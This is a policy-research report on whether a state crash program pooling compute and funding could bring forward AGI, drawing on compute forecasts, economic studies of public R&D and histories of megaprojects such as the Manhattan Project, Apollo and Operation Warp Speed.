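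One company might even have that much by the project's deadline. If OpenAI's compute quadruples in 2026 and again in 2027, it will reach 28 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI's internal forecast is lower, at "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Twelve gigawatts would support around 14 million H100 equivalents at Colossus 2's power per chip, and more with newer chips. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 100 million H100 equivalents worldwide by December 2027, with 15–20% going to each of the largest two or three companies. To stay well ahead of these companies, a national project would now need several times the 27 million chips that looked like a whole country's supply in 2025.

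Sites have grown quickly too. Workers began clearing land for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site had 278,000 H100 equivalents by October and 1.1 million by June 2026, at a cost of $35.8 billion. In early November Epoch AI still put the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts. Its latest estimate is 1,246 megawatts and almost 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which makes Colossus 2 the largest known AI data center by either measure. These estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4 or more.

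The largest training runs have grown more slowly than the trend. The largest that Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have disclosed little since early 2025, so there may have been larger runs. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) estimates that the largest pretraining run of 2026 used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and probably produced Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, they would have reached nearly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, or about 4 × 10²⁷ at fivefold a year.

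At 40% utilization and with 8-bit arithmetic, the existing Colossus 2 site alone could perform 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, twenty times what was used to train Grok 4. No developer is publicly known to have devoted a site like this to a single run, and Colossus 2 is divided among xAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool. A shortage of chips is therefore a poor explanation for the size of recent runs. Developers seem to have found better uses for the chips, and a national project would have to decide whether a single larger run would be more useful.

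If they were, the project's lead could be longer than two years. Nesov expects the largest pretraining run to reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP only in 2031. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub*, written in late 2025, projected that the largest run in two years would use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents, which would give 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2027 would come more than three years ahead of Nesov's forecast.

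### Whether one run could use all the chips

The 27 million chips would fill about eighteen sites the size of Colossus 2. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch AI expects by January 2028, would hold 3.7 million. A 100-day run confined to Hyperion could reach about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, an eighth of the headline figure.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI GPT-4.5, on multiple clusters, so training across sites is possible. Usually each group of chips processes different data and calculates a correction to the model. The groups then combine their corrections before the next step begins, so the slowest group or connection delays all the others. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At two bytes per parameter,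 one correction is 20 terabytes, which a link carrying 100 terabits a second would take 1.6 seconds to send. That would add little to a one-minute step but would nearly double a two-second step. GPT-4.5 shows that the method works at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a national run would be 500 times larger and spread over many more sites.

Different chips make pooling harder. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium need different software from Nvidia's chips, and they differ in speed and memory. Each developer has spent years fitting its training code to its own machines. If only OpenAI, Meta and xAI could combine their chips for one run, the pooling multiple would be 1.9 and the gain, at fourfold growth, would be just under six months. Anthropic's Nvidia chips would raise both figures somewhat. The TPUs and Trainium chips could still run experiments and serve customers, which would free Nvidia chips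 for the big run, but that requires moving existing products onto new hardware. Engineers could probably solve much of this in a year or two, but the work would use up some of the time that pooling is meant to save.

Berg and Ho acknowledge that trial runs take time, but they don't subtract that time from the gain. A cautious project might make the 150-fold jump from 1.3 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in two steps of about twelvefold each. If each step needed 100 days of training and another 100 days for preparation and analysis, a project that started today would finish in January 2028. With three smaller steps, it would finish that summer. Those dates assume that the pooled chips are available and working together on the first day. A war over Taiwan, which Berg and Ho mention as a possible setting for such a project, could cut off the supply of new chips.

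### Whether a larger run is the best use of compute

Developers use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, compared with 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went mostly to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

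A 100-day run on every chip would use 27% of a year's compute. Half of the year's compute may be serving customers, in which case the run would use more than half of the rest. If the project kept OpenAI's proportions, with half of its chips on inference and a tenth of the rest on final runs, 27 million H100 equivalents would support about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP of final training a year. With MiniMax's share for final runs, they would support 8 × 10²⁸. A government could order different proportions, but developers learn what to do with a large run from experiments. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer needs to be sure its algorithms are right before committing to a long and costly run.

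Recent models show that increasing scale without improving methods can bring little benefit. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. *Power & grid demand* reproduces Epoch AI's estimates that GPT-5 used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of what OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5.

Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which uses less of their arithmetic capacity than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining, so the 40% in the national calculation is above both ranges. At 10%, the same 27 million chips would perform less than 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100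 days. A target stated in FLOP is a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because a lower operation count doesn't make it a worse use of the chips.

Data may also run short. Nesov calculates that a pretraining run of 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would ideally use about fifteen times as much unique data as is available. Developers could make up the difference by repeating the data about four times and making the model about four times larger than otherwise. Nesov therefore expects a smaller improvement from the 2028 model to the 2031 model than from the 2026 model to the 2028 model. A project that jumped straight to this size would face the same shortage sooner, and its developers would have less time to find a way around it.

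The alternative is to pool compute for research and let the results determine the size of the final run. The table of pooling gains gives an upper limit on the benefit of this approach. Five developers under one direction would have 3.5 times the research compute of the largest, but the total number of experiments would stay the same. The gain would come from sharing results and not repeating each other's experiments. Some sharing already happens through publications, rumors and the study of competitors' models. Leaving aside any loss from ending competition, pooling could bring OpenAI's research forward by the full eleven months if it now learns nothing from its rivals, but would gain almost nothing if it already learns everything they know within weeks.

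## Statistical studies of public research money and mobilization

The earlier estimates of crowding out used illustrative elasticities. Economists have measured how private research responded when governments spent heavily on science and technology, although none has studied a race to AGI. Measuring this is difficult mainly because governments tend to fund fields that already look promising. Private research in those fields might have grown anyway, so simply comparing funded and unfunded fields would overstate the effect of public money. The better studies therefore use changes in public funding that had little to do with a field's own prospects, many of which came from wars and geopolitical scares.

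### Wartime research and the space race

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid companies and universities to develop military technologies and medical treatments. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on every invention OSRD funded to trace what happened afterwards in the places that did the work. Many of those places became technology clusters, with more high-tech start-ups and more jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute this mostly to agglomeration, in which inventors and companies attract others to the same place.

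The war largely determined which technologies got the money, but officials still chose the contractors, and some of the places they chose might have pulled ahead without OSRD. A cluster can also grow by attracting inventors from elsewhere, in which case the country gains less than the cluster does. Gross and Sampat note in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that advocates of new crash programs usually invoke the Manhattan Project rather than OSRD. Because OSRD ran a wide range of projects, the statistics provide little evidence about a single giant one.

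During the space race, NASA sought out companies that were already good at the work, so its contractors would probably have grown faster than average anyway. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the technologies in those reports to identify which industries in which counties had relevant skills before NASA existed. They then compared the growth of those industries with that of others from 1947 to 1992. Their 2023 working paper covers 19 manufacturing industries in 86 urban counties.

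Space industries in the counties with the right skills grew by 35 to 50% relative to the rest. They hired more people and installed more equipment, but they did not become more productive, and other industries nearby gained little. Each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for ordinary government spending, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. The earlier working paper estimated $1.60. A revision that large suggests the multiplier depends heavily on how it is calculated. Both versions found no productivity gain, so that result is probably more reliable, though neither estimate includes work at universities or at NASA's own research centers.

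A program with a low multiplier can still be fast. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that the program combined existing ideas and "sped up" their development. An AGI project would be meant to have the same effect. But he and Whalley measured the growth of factories and did not estimate how many years the money saved.

### Whether private research follows public money

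In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) directly measured how private research responds to government research funding, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. They used changes in defense spending to predict how much government research money each industry would receive, because defense budgets change largely for military and political reasons. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6% increase in privately funded research, and productivity also rose.

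Part of this response may come from companies preparing for weapons orders. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) find that when American defense research rises, military equipment soon rises by more, up to $1.88 for each dollar of research capital (the accumulated value of past research, less depreciation). A company that expects a large order has a reason to spend its own money on research, whether or not it received a grant.

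Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the whole American economy from 1948 to 2021. They reviewed every major change in research appropriations at five federal agencies and picked out those that were not made in response to economic conditions. Then they tracked what happened over the next 15 years. The table shows the results for an increase in nondefense appropriations large enough to raise the government's total research capital by 1%.

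| Time since the appropriation | What changed |
|---|---|
| First 18 months | Government research spending hardly moved |
| 3–8 years | The number of researchers rose by up to 0.5% |
| About 6 years | Government research spending peaked |
| 7–13 years | An index of valuable patents rose by up to 2% |
| About 10 years | New doctorates in science and engineering peaked, more than 1% higher |
| 8–15 years | Business productivity rose by about 0.2% |

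Some of the productivity gain came from roads, schools and other public works that state and local governments built in the same years. Excluding these, the direct effect of a 1% increase in government research capital is about 0.11%. That capital averaged 6.6% of GDP, so a 1% increase equals 0.066% of GDP, and a gain of 0.11% implies a return of roughly 167% a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates for nondefense research range from 140 to 210%. These returns are very high, but they take most of a decade to appear.

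Defense research produced no lasting gain in productivity. About five years after an increase in defense research funding, companies had added 85 cents of their own research capital for each federal dollar. The effect later reversed, and their research capital fell as much as 88 cents per federal dollar below where it would otherwise have been. Nondefense funding added at most 20 cents of private research capital per federal dollar.

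Fieldhouse and Mertens's results for NASA are hard to reconcile with Kantor and Whalley's. When they use only changes in NASA's appropriations, national productivity still rises by about 0.2%, though later than it does for other agencies and too late to have helped with the Moon landings. National data can reflect the effects of ideas that spread far from the contractors' factories, which a comparison between counties would miss. But NASA's budget had one enormous rise and fall, so other changes in the economy during the same decades could distort the estimate.

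### Scientists' pay

Public money can also raise the price of research, because most research spending goes to salaries and the number of scientists changes slowly. Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) uses wages from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, to show that a significant part of any increase in federal research spending goes into higher pay. Physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did much of the defense work, gained the most. Postrel's *Rerouting the pork barrel* reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the same raises, so a general boom in engineering pay is unlikely to explain the pattern.

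Goolsbee calculates that the usual estimates of the effect of research policy may be 30 to 50% too high because they count researchers' raises as research. A program that seemed to produce 10% more research would have produced about 7% more. Companies that receive nothing from the government also bear some of the cost. If federal projects bid up the pay of electrical engineers, a computer maker has to pay its own engineers more and can afford fewer.

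Higher pay should eventually bring more people into science, but only if universities train them. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, Romer (2001) argued that American policy had subsidized companies' demand for scientists without checking whether the education system would respond. The doctorate counts in the table suggest that it does, after most of a decade.

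### Chinese contracts and subsidies

The study closest to AI concerns facial recognition in China, where police departments buy the software from private firms and often give them access to surveillance video in the process. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, estimated how much video each department could collect and compared firms' software output before and after they won a contract. Firms with contracts from departments that could collect a lot of video went on to develop substantially more commercial software than firms with contracts from departments that could collect little.

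The researchers had expected the police work to take engineers away from commercial products but found the opposite, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022). Yang speculates that this is because firms can use the same algorithm for both kinds of customer. However, all the firms compared had won police contracts, so the comparison isolates the benefit of the data and is much weaker evidence about the effect of government purchases in general. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), Beraja and his colleagues warn that a surveillance state's demand for AI can also distort innovation and crowd out resources.

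Ordinary subsidies have done much worse. *Picking winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2023) compared direct government subsidies with the productivity of China's publicly traded companies from 2007 to 2018. Less productive firms tended to get more money, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies labeled as support for research and innovation had no statistically significant benefit, according to the researchers' VoxChina article. The clearest effect was a small and perhaps temporary rise in employment, which may have been what officials wanted.

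These results are largely descriptive. If officials send money to firms already in trouble, slow growth afterwards partly reflects that trouble. The data also leave out cheap loans, government purchases and other support. But a second study is consistent with them. In *Does Made in China 2025 Work for China?*, Branstetter and Li compared listed firms that this industrial plan targeted with firms that it didn't, before and after it began. The targeted firms seem to have received more innovation subsidies, but there was little sign that they did more research or became more productive.

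### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose a government program raises researchers' pay by 5%, and a private company keeps the same staff doing the same work. The company now spends more on research without doing more of it. A study of spending would correctly conclude that public money had attracted private money, and a study of pay would correctly conclude that public money had raised the price of research.

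Whether public money produces more research depends first on how many suitable people are available. Employment at NASA's contractors rose more than twelvefold, from 30,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. Such growth is possible only if people from neighboring industries can do the work. Even so, Kantor and Whalley found that inventors in space industries moved toward the counties receiving the money. Far fewer people can lead frontier AI research, so an AGI project is closer to the case of the physicists Goolsbee studied.

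The time allowed for adjustment also matters, and this explanation has the strongest evidence. Most comparisons between studies mix different countries, decades and methods, but Fieldhouse and Mertens get opposite answers about defense money from the same data and method, depending on whether they look five years ahead or much further. Goolsbee's result mostly covers the period before new scientists arrive, while Gross and Sampat's clusters had decades to grow. A program meant to bring forward a technology expected within five years would be over before most of the adjustment happened.

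The last explanation is that private buyers already wanted the same things in some cases but not in others. No company in 1961 was trying to put people on the Moon, so NASA had no commercial rival for finished spacecraft, although it did compete for engineers. Facial recognition already had private customers, but government contracts still helped firms because they could use the same data and code for government and private customers. Chips and researchers committed to a government training run can't serve private customers at the same time. Public money would therefore be more likely to help private AI developers if it produced data or published results than if it bought chips or hired researchers.

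### From average effects to a date

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen's estimate comes from industries where public money was a substantial part of research, so it does not apply to AI if the public share is tiny. If a government that spends $10 billion a year on AI doubled that amount, the estimate would imply a rise in private spending of at least 40%, or nearly $400 billion on TrendForce's figure for 2026. An extra $10 billion would not plausibly have that effect.

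Estimates per dollar are safer. If each dollar of an Apollo-sized program drew in 20 cents of private spending, the peak response to nondefense research, that spending would save about two more weeks at the current growth rate of chip supply. At 85 cents, the short-lived peak for defense research, that spending would save about two months. Both figures ignore shortages of chips and power, and the defense response took about five years to peak.

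Even these figures come from an economy very different from today's AI industry. Over the postwar period, government research capital was slightly larger than business research capital, which averaged 6.3% of GDP. Even an Apollo-sized AI program would be much smaller than private spending on AI, and no study here covers a field where private firms outspent the state so heavily on the same goal.

The outcomes also differ, since patents and productivity are averages over many projects, most of which had no single end goal. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from individual programs may not represent public research as a whole. Equally, economists can't use an average over 70 years of appropriations to predict how a particular crash program will go. To estimate how much time a program's funding saved, they would need to know when the goal would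 have been reached without it, and no such date exists for the Moon landing.

The evidence suggests that the effect of public money on AGI timelines depends on what AGI still requires. If developers mostly need to scale up and combine existing methods, the space race is the better guide, and money might save time even if it produces no wider economic benefit. If they need new ideas, the better guide is the research appropriations that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, which took eight years or more to raise productivity.

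## Histories of earlier state megaprojects

Earlier crash programs also differed in whether they mainly had to build things or discover them. The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed (the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines) started from largely known science. In the 1980s, one Japanese and one American program tried to reach machine intelligence in about ten years and failed.

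### The Manhattan Project

When the American government began funding uranium research in 1940, physicists understood in principle how a chain reaction would work, though nobody had produced one. In July 1941 a British group, the MAUD Committee, estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. According to the Department of Energy's official history (2010), this estimate was a turning point for the American effort. The Army took over construction in 1942, put Leslie Groves in charge that September, and tested a bomb on July 16, 1945.

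Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders were considering three ways to separate it and a reactor that would make plutonium, another bomb material. They could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pushing all four toward production. By November they had decided to go directly from research to full-scale plants, as Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*.

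Backing rival methods was expensive, but it protected the project from bad predictions. The MAUD Committee had recommended only gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, and had dismissed four other methods. The Americans used three of the four, including the reactors that made the plutonium for the July test and the Nagasaki bomb. Lenfle points out that managers also combined methods instead of choosing one, feeding partly enriched uranium from one plant into another.

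Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945:

| Use | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium plants | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | 64 | 3% |
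| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The Manhattan Project spent about 8% of its money on Los Alamos and other research, and more than 80% on its two production sites. The three uranium separation plants cost just over $1 billion, ten to twenty times the $50–100 million that an American committee had estimated in November 1941.

The Manhattan Project's monthly spending rose from less than $1 million in December 1942 to $111 million in August 1944. According to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but about half a million people worked on the bomb at some point before the end of the war. The difference is due to turnover, which averaged 20% a month among construction workers at Hanford. Los Alamos never had more than a couple of thousand employees.

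Companies ran the plants under contract. DuPont built and operated Hanford, for example, and Union Carbide ran the gaseous diffusion plant. The government took the land by eminent domain, and the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* notes that some residents had only 30 days to leave. Some of the uranium was already in the country, in 1,200 tons of high-grade ore stored on Staten Island.

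The project's legal priority was lower than its reputation suggests. According to the Manhattan District's *General Priorities Program*, officials kept the project's overall rating level with other war construction to avoid attracting attention. The rating began at AA-3 in July 1942 and reached AA-1 only in July 1944. But the project could give an individual order the top rating, AAA, when a shortage threatened to cause a delay. Groves could therefore get a critical machine quickly without putting hundreds of sites ahead of the rest of the war effort.

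It is unclear how much time the Manhattan Project saved. In May 1941 an American committee thought that a bomb was possible with more funding, but not before 1945. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, hoped to have one in 1944. The bomb was ready in 1945, so even with almost unlimited money the project finished no earlier than the committee's cautious forecast. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the American test. That gap is weak evidence of how much time the crash program saved, because Soviet scientists had stolen American designs and knew that a bomb would work.

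### Apollo and the first buyers of chips

President Kennedy set Apollo's goal in May 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. The Congressional Research Service put the program's cost at about $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 years, compared with $22 billion over five years for the Manhattan Project. NASA made less use of rival methods than the Manhattan Project had. In 1962 it chose a single route to the Moon, in which a small lander would separate from a mother ship in lunar orbit, and its contractors built the parts for that plan. Later it saved time by testing all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on the first flight.

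Apollo also made the government the first big customer for integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of silicon. In 1962 NASA announced that Apollo's guidance computer would use them. Critics considered the choice reckless, according to the Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*. The Air Force soon also chose integrated circuits for its Minuteman II missile. Slomovic, quoted in FedTech (2018), credits these two decisions with moving chips into large-scale production.

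An article on the website Whitridge gives the government's share of American chip purchases as 100% in 1962, 85% in 1963 and 1964, and 72% in 1965. Total volume in 1965 was 20 times that of 1962. Private buyers, who bought no chips in 1962, therefore bought more than five times that year's total output in 1965, while the government also bought much more than before. The article gives the price of a basic chip in 1969 as $1.58, when new chips did more and were more reliable.

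Apollo's share is less certain. NASA reports that the engineers designing the guidance computer had used about 60% of the world's available chips by 1963. FedTech gives the same share for the mid-1960s. That date seems too late, because the Computer History Museum's *1962* reports that Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer by 1965.

The Apollo guidance computers used about 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, for a total of $4–6 million. That small sum mattered because there were few other buyers. Buying 60% of the world's AI chips today would cost a government several hundred billion dollars a year.

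### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed is a closer parallel to AI development because private companies were already working toward its goal. The US government announced it in May 2020 and aimed for 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021. It backed six vaccine candidates of three types. Companies normally wait for trial results before making a vaccine in bulk, since the vaccine might fail. The government took on much of that risk so that manufacturing could start during the trials.

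In July 2020, Operation Warp Speed signed an advance purchase contract to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Regulators authorized it on December 11 and Moderna's vaccine a week later. Production was slower than planned, with about 64 million doses released by the end of January. Only three of the program's six candidates won American authorization within a year of its announcement, which again shows the value of backing several.

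The program probably saved some companies more time than others. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had started before the announcement and took no American development money, so they might have reached authorization at about the same time without it. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and had never brought a product to market, so public money probably made a bigger difference there. All the companies benefited from years of earlier research on coronaviruses and messenger RNA.

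### Two attempts at machine intelligence

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project from 1982 to 1992 to build computers that could reason by logic, with many processors working at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives its budget as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff as around 100 young engineers. Tokyo Weekender credits the project with 382 patents, 100 free software packages, and advances in parallel processing, but the project did not produce the intelligent machines it had promised.

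People who knew Japan's Fifth Generation project disagree about whether it failed. When it wound down in 1992, its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told the New York Times, in a report reprinted by San José State University, that critics now faulted it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals." Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that its aim was always basic research for the whole world, not commercial success. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considers the original plan the project's most valuable product, because making it brought Japan's experts together and gave industry a shared view of the future. The project's specialized machines had to compete with ordinary commercial computers, which were improving quickly.

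Congress's alarm over the Japanese project helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) win money for its Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned that history and later withdrew its funding, and the book is critical of the agency. Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, planned for better chips to support new computer designs, which would support AI software. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, added three military applications with deadlines because he thought Congress would not pay for research without them.

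The Navy got two useful planning systems, but DARPA canceled the other two applications, a self-driving army vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and computer vision had seemed the most promising technologies in 1983 but were the biggest disappointments. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their targets. One logistics program reportedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the initiative had spent on AI.

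Roland and Shiman blame poor coordination for part of Strategic Computing's failure. DARPA tried at least eight management plans in a decade, the three people who launched the program all left in 1985, and budget cuts followed. Roland and Shiman see a deeper cause in the program's dependence on inventions that nobody had made, which meant that no schedule could guarantee they would be ready together. Apollo's managers, by contrast, could fix a lagging part with more money because every part was available or within reach. Bowen notes in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending heavily on AI.

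Small budgets are another possible explanation. Adjusted for inflation, Strategic Computing cost about 6% as much as the Manhattan Project, and the Fifth Generation project cost even less. But a large budget was not enough by itself in energy research. The Congressional Research Service found that federal energy research cost about $118 billion in 2008 dollars over the 35 years after the oil shocks of the 1970s, more than Apollo, without a comparable breakthrough.

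### What separates the cases

Four conditions might explain why some programs succeeded. The last row applies them to an American AGI project today.

| Program | Was the science known? | Was there no private rival? | Were inputs within national reach? | Was the end point measurable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | In principle | Yes | Yes | A nuclear explosion | Reached in 1945 |
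| Apollo | Mostly | Yes | Yes | A landing and safe return by 1970 | Reached in 1969 |
| Warp Speed | Mostly | No | Mostly | Authorization and a number of doses | Vaccines in 2020, most doses later |
| Fifth Generation | No | No | Mostly | Not agreed | Main goal missed |
| Strategic Computing | No | No | Mostly | For the applications only | Main goal missed |
| AGI project, late 2026 | Partly | No | Only in part | Not agreed | |

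Warp Speed shows that a government can succeed in a field where companies are already active. National control of inputs does not guarantee success, since the two computing programs had most of the inputs they needed and still failed. The other two conditions, well-understood science and a clear end point, fit the results better, but their effects can't be separated because the three successes had both and the two failures had neither. The successes were also larger, and each responded to a war, a superpower rivalry or a pandemic. With five cases, any of these differences could be the cause.

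The choice of cases makes this problem worse. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked, and anyone who looks for common features in famous successes will find some. None of the five cases can be compared with a similar project that ran without government money. The conditions are therefore useful for deciding what to ask about an AGI project, but not for estimating its probability of success.

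AI developers are better placed scientifically than DARPA was in 1983, because they have working systems and reliable ways to improve them, including using more compute. But they have no known threshold comparable to the critical mass of an atomic bomb. The American committee of November 1941 estimated that mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms, and physicists could narrow this wide range by measuring how uranium behaves. No measurement yet shows how much compute is enough for AGI, or whether compute is the main thing missing.

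The condition about private rivals is clearly not met, since companies already spend far more on AI than even an Apollo-sized program would. Advance purchases like those in Operation Warp Speed would therefore help most with memory and power, where suppliers are still reluctant to build more capacity.

An American government could take land and redirect electricity at home, as it did in 1942, but it couldn't secure every input to an AGI project this way. It depends on Taiwan and South Korea for chips and memory, and it can't order new factories there.

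Without an agreed test for AGI, a state program may drift toward a goal it can measure. After Strategic Computing's search for machine intelligence stalled, for example, its managers pursued a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second, and the field eventually built one. An AGI program could likewise set a target of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and reach it without producing AGI.

### The argument over the analogy

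According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the US Department of Energy has called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and promised that the United States would win. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China is ahead because it invests in talent and steady research funding, which the article presents as lessons of the Manhattan Project. Both may matter for AI, but the Manhattan Project is a poor example of steady funding, because it put most of its money into factories and finished in a few years.

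In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) concludes from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb that its scientists kept working despite knowing the danger, for some of the same reasons that AI developers give today. He infers that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible. His argument is about whether people would stop, so it doesn't show whether a government could make them go faster.

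Gibbons accepts that the nuclear comparison draws attention to the danger of giving a few people enormous power. But unlike a president deciding whether to launch a weapon, the head of an AI company decides whether to release a product that millions of people can use and misuse. She wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats, and a crash program would give it less.

The economic historian Adam Tooze raises the objection most relevant to speed. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project"), published in the Arabic edition of his Financial Times column, Tooze (2026) describes the bomb as a model of state industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of private search engines and advertising, and its developers now depend increasingly on Wall Street. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) adds that historical comparisons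 tend to comfort people because they already know how the earlier events ended. He also repeats a colleague's point that canceling the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash.

Tooze is right about who pays for AI today, but that could change. If investors pulled out, public money would make more of a difference than it does now, although the government would first have to replace much of their spending.

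## US federal computing and AI-for-science programs

The US government compares its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but the program is meant to speed up science, not to build AGI. President Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to McKenzie in *White House's Genesis Mission aims to boost science with AI*. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission.

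Since October 2026, the department has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, in its announcements for what it called AI in July. The new term can mislead, because the projects have not changed in kind and an "SI supercomputer" is a machine with a lot of AI chips.

### What the mission funds

The mission's technical core is the American Science and Security Platform, which connects supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reported that work on the platform began in December 2025 with $320 million in awards, mostly to national laboratories. Research teams that win awards get computing time and access to the platform's AI agents and to models from companies.

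In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for research teams and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. It chose 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, although 157 companies take part. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to design, license and build nuclear plants faster. The selections were not yet grants, and the department could still cancel any of them during negotiations, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

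In October, the Department of Energy added 12 larger Phase II awards, worth $159 million in all, and six smaller ones. These brought the first-year total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Most of the new projects apply AI to a single scientific problem, such as the structure of RNA or the extraction of rare earths. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* predicts that many of the mission's goals will require specially built models because ordinary language models will not be enough. Such work may produce good science without making general AI systems more capable.

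### New money and moved money

The headline amounts come from very different places.

| Money | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First awards, December 2025 | $320 million | The 2025 tax law and other Energy Department appropriations |
| Agency commitments, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Budgets of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies |
| White House request for 2027 | $1.2 billion | Funds that Congress had approved for hydrogen projects |
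| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Up to $468 million | Annual appropriations, not yet law |
| Company pledges by November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Computing credits, AI tools and access to models |

insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) shows that the tax law gave the first awards at least some new money. The $5 billion seems to be mostly redirected from existing budgets. Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the money would come from the participating agencies and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The $5 billion is also not all cash for AI, since the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists datasets and research facilities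 among the contributions.

Even if all $5 billion were new money spent on chips and data centers, it would equal about two days of the private spending TrendForce forecast for 2026.

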